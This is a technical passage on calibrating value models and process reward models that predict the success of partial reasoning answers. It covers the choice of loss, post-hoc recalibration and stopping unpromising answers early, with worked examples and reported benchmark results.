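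Tests for drift in the predictions work better over long stretches than over single tokens, because a drift of 0.0001 per token is hard to detect but adds up to 0.2 over 2,000 tokens. The last comparison should be with the outcomes, because a model that is always 0.1 too high shows no drift before the answers end. With 2,500 rollouts from different prompts, the average gap between the starting predictions and the outcomes has a standard error of at most about 0.01.

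A constant prediction equal to the success rate passes this test. A stricter test groups answers by their current prediction and checks whether each group's average prediction stays the same, so answers at 0.7 should still average 0.7 a few hundred tokens later. True values always pass, but predictions that are calibrated at every position can still fail. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 after step A and 0.1 after step B, which are equally common, but later no longer distinguishes them and predicts 0.4 after both. Its predictions remain calibrated, but the average for the group that was at 0.7 falls to 0.4, which shows that the model has lost information.

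### Thousands of labels from one outcome

All the labels in a rollout copy the same outcome, so their noise is correlated. The noise in a label is y − p, the outcome minus the true value at that prefix. For an earlier and a later prefix of the same rollout, the correlation between the two noises is

√(average of p(1 − p) at the later point / average of p(1 − p) at the earlier point).

The formula holds because the change in value between the two points is uncorrelated with whatever remains uncertain afterwards. In the tree, p(1 − p) is 0.24 at the prompt and averages 0.15 after the first step, so the correlation is 0.79. The correlation is close to 1 when the value barely changes between two tokens.

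If the noise in every pair of labels had a correlation of 0.79, then 500 labels from one rollout would give an estimate of the average error about as precise as one from 1.3 independent outcomes. The effective sample size is therefore much closer to the number of rollouts than to the number of tokens. It can be even smaller if many rollouts start from the same few prompts, because a network that misjudges a prompt makes a similar error on all of its rollouts. The extra tokens help by training the network on many different prefixes, but they do little to average out luck.

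Cross-entropy and squared error both add up the errors as though each token had its own outcome, even though all the tokens in an answer share one. This leaves the best prediction unchanged with unlimited data, but makes a small dataset look larger than it is. Treating prefixes as independent can also make an evaluation unreliable. If an engineer splits prefixes at random into training and test sets, most test prefixes have near-copies with the same label in the training set. Splitting by prompt prevents this, and resampling whole prompts gives realistic error bars.

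### When a proper loss leads to calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is nearly calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower the loss on new data. This holds even if its predictions are far from the true probabilities.

Suppose a model gives some prefixes a 0.8 probability of success, but only 60% of them succeed. Changing those predictions to 0.6 lowers their average squared error by 0.04 and their average cross-entropy by about 0.105. With any strictly proper loss, this kind of correction lowers the average loss of any miscalibrated model, but not of a perfectly calibrated one.

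A real network can't make arbitrary adjustments, so the theorem allows only smooth ones. Let η be a function whose value changes no faster than the prediction q, and replace q with q + η(q), keeping the result between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap G is the largest reduction in average squared error that any such adjustment achieves. The researchers measure calibration with the smooth calibration error S, which is the largest possible average of

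(y − q) × η(q),

where η also stays between −1 and 1. The theorem is

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

Adding η(q) to the predictions lowers the average squared error by twice the average of (y − q)η(q), minus the average of η(q)². The first term is at most 2S, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take the η that attains S and add only S × η(q). The reduction is then at least 2S² − S² = S², and clipping the result to the allowed range never raises the squared error. A model that is 0.1 too high everywhere meets the lower bound exactly, because S is 0.1 and subtracting 0.1 from its predictions lowers the squared error by 0.01.

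Smoothness also makes S less sensitive than the ECE to small changes in the predictions. Suppose a model predicts 0.499 for prefixes that all succeed and 0.501 for an equal number that all fail. With a bin edge at 0.5, the ECE is about 0.5, yet moving every prediction by 0.001, to 0.5, would make it zero. S is only about 0.0005 for the original predictions.

For cross-entropy, the adjustments instead change the logit by at most 4 in either direction. If G′ is the largest reduction in cross-entropy from any allowed adjustment, then S is at most √(G′/2). S is therefore guaranteed to be 0.05 or less if no allowed adjustment lowers the squared error by more than 0.0025, or if none lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.005.

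The theorem gives no reason to prefer either loss. It does give a reason to prefer networks that can adjust their own outputs, which a simple head often can't do. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression on a single feature x. Failures are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and successes from −1 to 3. The true probability of success is 0 for x below −1, 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, and 1 for x above 1. The fitted S-curve predicts about 0.81 at x = 1, so cases with predictions just below 0.81 succeed half the time, while cases with predictions just above it always succeed. Squared error with the same sigmoid would have the same problem, because no S-curve of this kind can match three flat steps.

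The researchers suggest that many modern networks are well calibrated because greater depth gives them more capacity to correct their own predictions. A few extra layers can represent a smooth adjustment to the predictions, so if that adjustment would lower the loss, training has probably already made it. They present this last step as a conjecture about gradient descent.

### What each loss guarantees about averages

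The simplest adjustment is to shift every logit by the same amount, which a head can do by changing its constant b. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to b is the average of q − y over the training data, and it is zero at a minimum. The average prediction on that data therefore equals the average outcome, even if the model fits individual prefixes badly. The same is true of squared error with a linear head.

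Training with squared error through a sigmoid can make the average prediction differ from the success rate, because the extra factor of q(1 − q) in the gradient, where q is the prediction, means that only a weighted average of the errors has to be zero. Suppose two equally common prefixes have true values of 0.02 and 0.5, and the model can shift both logits together but must keep the second 2 above the first. Cross-entropy gives predictions of about 0.09 and 0.43, which average to the correct success rate of 0.26, while squared error gives about 0.11 and 0.47, which average 0.29.

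This advantage of cross-entropy applies only to the average over all training tokens, so errors of opposite sign at early and late positions can still cancel. Giving the head a separate constant for each range of positions adds only a few parameters and, by the same argument, makes the average correct within each range.

### Memorized prompts and a changing policy

The theorem concerns the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. The two losses are almost the same for a network trained for a single pass over a huge dataset. Błasiok and colleagues contrast this with an earlier generation of image classifiers, which nearly memorized small datasets and were poorly calibrated.

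Value models may be closer to those classifiers than the size of their datasets suggests, because millions of labeled tokens may come from only a few thousand prompts. A large network can memorize that a prompt's rollouts succeeded and then predict nearly 1 for prefixes whose true value is 0.7. This lowers the training loss with either cross-entropy or squared error. The features it learned this way can make it equally confident on unfamiliar prompts, with less justification. Comparing training prompts with held-out ones at the same positions would reveal the overconfidence.

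A value model can also lose calibration when the language model changes. If the policy in the tree starts taking step A nine times in ten, a value model that was exactly right becomes 0.24 too low at the prompt. Its loss on the old rollouts stays the same, so calibration has to be tested on fresh rollouts from the current policy.

### Recalibrating afterwards

An engineer can also adjust the predictions after training, using outcomes from held-out prompts. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T. With T = 2, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.19, which helps if the model is overconfident. But 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't fix a model that is too optimistic throughout. Platt scaling can correct this because it also adds a constant to every logit.

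Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the predictions, merges neighboring groups until their success rates never decrease, and replaces each prediction with its group's success rate. Those rates minimize both squared error and cross-entropy among all non-decreasing functions, so the choice of loss doesn't matter at this stage. Isotonic regression needs more data than fitting one or two parameters, and it can output exactly 0 or 1 at the ends, where a few outcomes may happen to be all failures or all successes.

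A small amount of data can be enough to correct calibration if the error has a simple shape. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lowered a model's ECE on individual reasoning steps from 0.073 to 0.011 with 100 labels. A Platt correction fitted only on maths problems also worked in other domains, except code. However, these predictions are about whether a step is correct, not whether the finished answer will succeed. The paper also shows how far the score of a reward model trained on preferences between answers can be from a probability. After being passed through a sigmoid, the score predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

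A single calibration curve gives equal predictions the same correction wherever they occur in an answer. If 0.6 is too high early and too low late, the engineer needs a separate curve for each range of positions. Park and colleagues found a broader form of this limit when they tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the success rate in its bin. These methods often helped when a weak language model made nearly every prediction too high, but they typically failed on AIME competition problems after being fitted on easier ones.

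Their alternative was to retrain the head and a few small added weight matrices, so that the correction could depend on the question and the position of the step. For data, they took 500 training problems, sampled eight solutions to each, and ran eight continuations from every step. The results for the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B include:

| Problems | Model that continues | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
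|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The third row is weak evidence, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems and predicting 0 for everything would do about as well. The last row is better evidence, since R1-Qwen-7B solves about 14%.

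The retraining used a quantile loss, which for the median is the absolute error, rather than cross-entropy or squared error. Absolute error would push predictions to 0 or 1 if the labels were single outcomes, but here they were success rates over eight continuations. The retraining also produced a 10% quantile, a deliberately low estimate, for a rule that decides how many answers to sample. On MATH500 with Llama-3.2-1B, the original scores overestimated success so much that the rule drew about one answer per problem and solved 23%. With the retrained low estimate, the rule used 64% of a 64-answer budget and solved 46%, close to the 48% from using the whole budget. Part of that gain comes from the estimate being deliberately low, not from calibration itself.

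Good calibration didn't guarantee good ranking in these tests. Another reward model, ReasonEval, was fairly well calibrated from the start, yet choosing answers by its scores often did worse than picking one at random.

### A process reward model trained with cross-entropy

Qiao and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on how well cross-entropy calibrates predictions for unfinished answers. They trained a standard process reward model on success rates, then compared its predictions with the success rate of 16 continuations per prefix on four sets of questions about images. The model had an average ECE of 0.257 and an average Brier score of 0.209. Sampling noise can account for at most 0.016 of that Brier score.

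On MMStar, one of the sets, the language model answers 66% of questions correctly. If unfinished answers succeed at about the same rate, always predicting 0.66 would give a Brier score of at most 0.224. The value model, trained with a proper loss, scored 0.236 on these unfamiliar questions, which would be slightly worse than the constant prediction.

The same kind of model did much better on held-out data from a source it had trained on, with labels from the same language model. The histogram of its errors was centered on zero. That supports the theory but doesn't establish calibration, because predictions of 0.9 could still be too high while predictions of 0.1 are too low.

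They then improved the predictions while still using cross-entropy. They trained several heads, gave more weight to those that had predicted held-out success rates well, and shifted the weights toward lower predictions. The average ECE fell to 0.186. Lowering the predictions helps when the original model's predictions are too high, but could make them worse when they aren't. The results pool all positions, and no version used squared error.

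### Stopping unpromising answers

Davidov and colleagues made a prediction at every token and acted on it. They used two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. Their value model was a probe, a two-layer network with roughly 10,000 parameters that reads the frozen language model's final hidden state. They trained the probe with cross-entropy, labeling every prefix with the final outcome, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

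Let r be the value of giving up. If the values are exact, stopping whenever the value falls below r does at least as well on average as finishing every answer. We can prove this by working backwards from the last step, where the rule gets the larger of r and the value of finishing. At any earlier step, the rule either stops and gets r, which is more than the value of finishing, or continues to prefixes where we have already shown that it does at least as well as finishing. In the tree with r = 0.2, the rule's average value is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.45, compared with 0.4 for finishing every answer.

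The rule isn't always the best one, because a poor answer may recover. Suppose stopping earns r = 0.2, and a prefix has a value of 0.15 because the next step has a 20% chance of raising the value to 0.75 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0. Waiting one step before deciding earns 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.31 on average, which is more than stopping now. When the researchers compare their rule with rules that decide at one fixed token, they include a correction for such recoveries. They also prove that their rule is optimal if the language model already answers as well as any model could.

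In practice, they set the threshold so that the rule would stop a chosen share of answers. With 90% stopped, the accuracy of the remaining answers on OlympiadBench was:

| | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 16% | 43% |
| Best method that reads only the prompt | 34% | 69% |
| Best method that decides at token 100 | 33% | 75% |
| Probe at every token | 64% | 91% |

On GSM8K, both models start near 88%, and the probe reached 92% with a tenth of the answers stopped and 99% with nine tenths stopped. The probe also beat the other methods when trained on one set of problems and tested on the other.

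Although accuracy among the survivors is high, the rule discards about 60% of Phi-3-mini's correct answers, since 64% of the remaining tenth is only 6.4% of all problems. The comparison also favors the probe, because an answer survives only if its predictions stay high to the end, when the probe can see nearly all of it. Still, when the rule stopped 90% of answers, it stopped them on average before 15% of their full length, and it saved 92–95% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt.

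These accuracies depend only on the order of the predictions, not on calibration. In the appendix on calibration, the researchers compare predictions with outcomes at the prompt and at the moment of stopping, and find some miscalibration in every combination of model and dataset. They fitted isotonic regression at each threshold to estimate the value of r it really represented. They don't report an ECE or results by token position, and they didn't train a probe with squared error.

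It is good to test calibration at the token where a stopping rule stops, because calibration at ordinary tokens doesn't carry over to it. The rule stops at the first low prediction among hundreds, which tends to be one where the error happens to be negative. Suppose the true value stays at 0.4 for 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.2, and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each prediction has a 2.3% chance of falling below the threshold, but the chance that at least one does is about 90%. Errors at neighboring tokens are usually similar, which makes the real effect smaller. Averaging predictions over a short window, or recalibrating on the tokens where the rule stops, would reduce this bias further.

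### The best case for squared error

Squared error is most attractive when the network can memorize its training outcomes. For example, a network might recognize a prefix whose recorded outcome is a success and initially predict 0.5 for it. If the logit can move freely with a learning rate of 1, cross-entropy raises the prediction to about 0.99 after 100 updates and 0.9999 after 10,000. Squared error through a sigmoid raises it to about 0.94 and 0.995 after the same numbers of updates. A linear head trained with squared error stops at exactly 1, where the gradient is zero.

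Squared error approaches certainty more slowly, so it could give better calibrated predictions if training ends early. Ghosh and colleagues' tests with wrong image labels also suggest this, since models trained with squared error memorized those labels less. But if the true value is 0.7, a prediction of 0.995 is hardly better than 0.9999, and even 0.94 is far too high. Using held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, or collecting more prompts, addresses the cause of this overconfidence under either loss.

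Refitting the value model as the policy changes also takes little compute with squared error. For a linear head on fixed features, you can solve for the best weights directly, while cross-entropy needs repeated steps. Choi and colleagues used linear regression for this reason. Their probe takes as input the policy's hidden states and the uncertainty of its token choices, and they retrain it on a buffer of recent rollouts at every step of reinforcement learning.

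Before using the probe in training, they compared it with a critic as large as the policy and trained on the same rollouts. The policies ranged from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, and the tasks included maths, code and tool use. The probe was competitive with the critic and often more accurate when judged against the average success of eight attempts at each prompt. However, the probe had more information, because it could read a complete rollout and the critic couldn't. To stop the probe from simply judging that rollout, they trained it on the outcomes of other rollouts from the same prompt.

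The probe therefore predicts the value of a prompt, not of each prefix. The tests show that squared error on a simple head can produce useful value estimates, but they measured accuracy and correlation, not calibration. At intermediate tokens, a linear probe would need its outputs clipped to between 0 and 1, which can disturb the match between average predictions and average outcomes that least squares otherwise guarantees.
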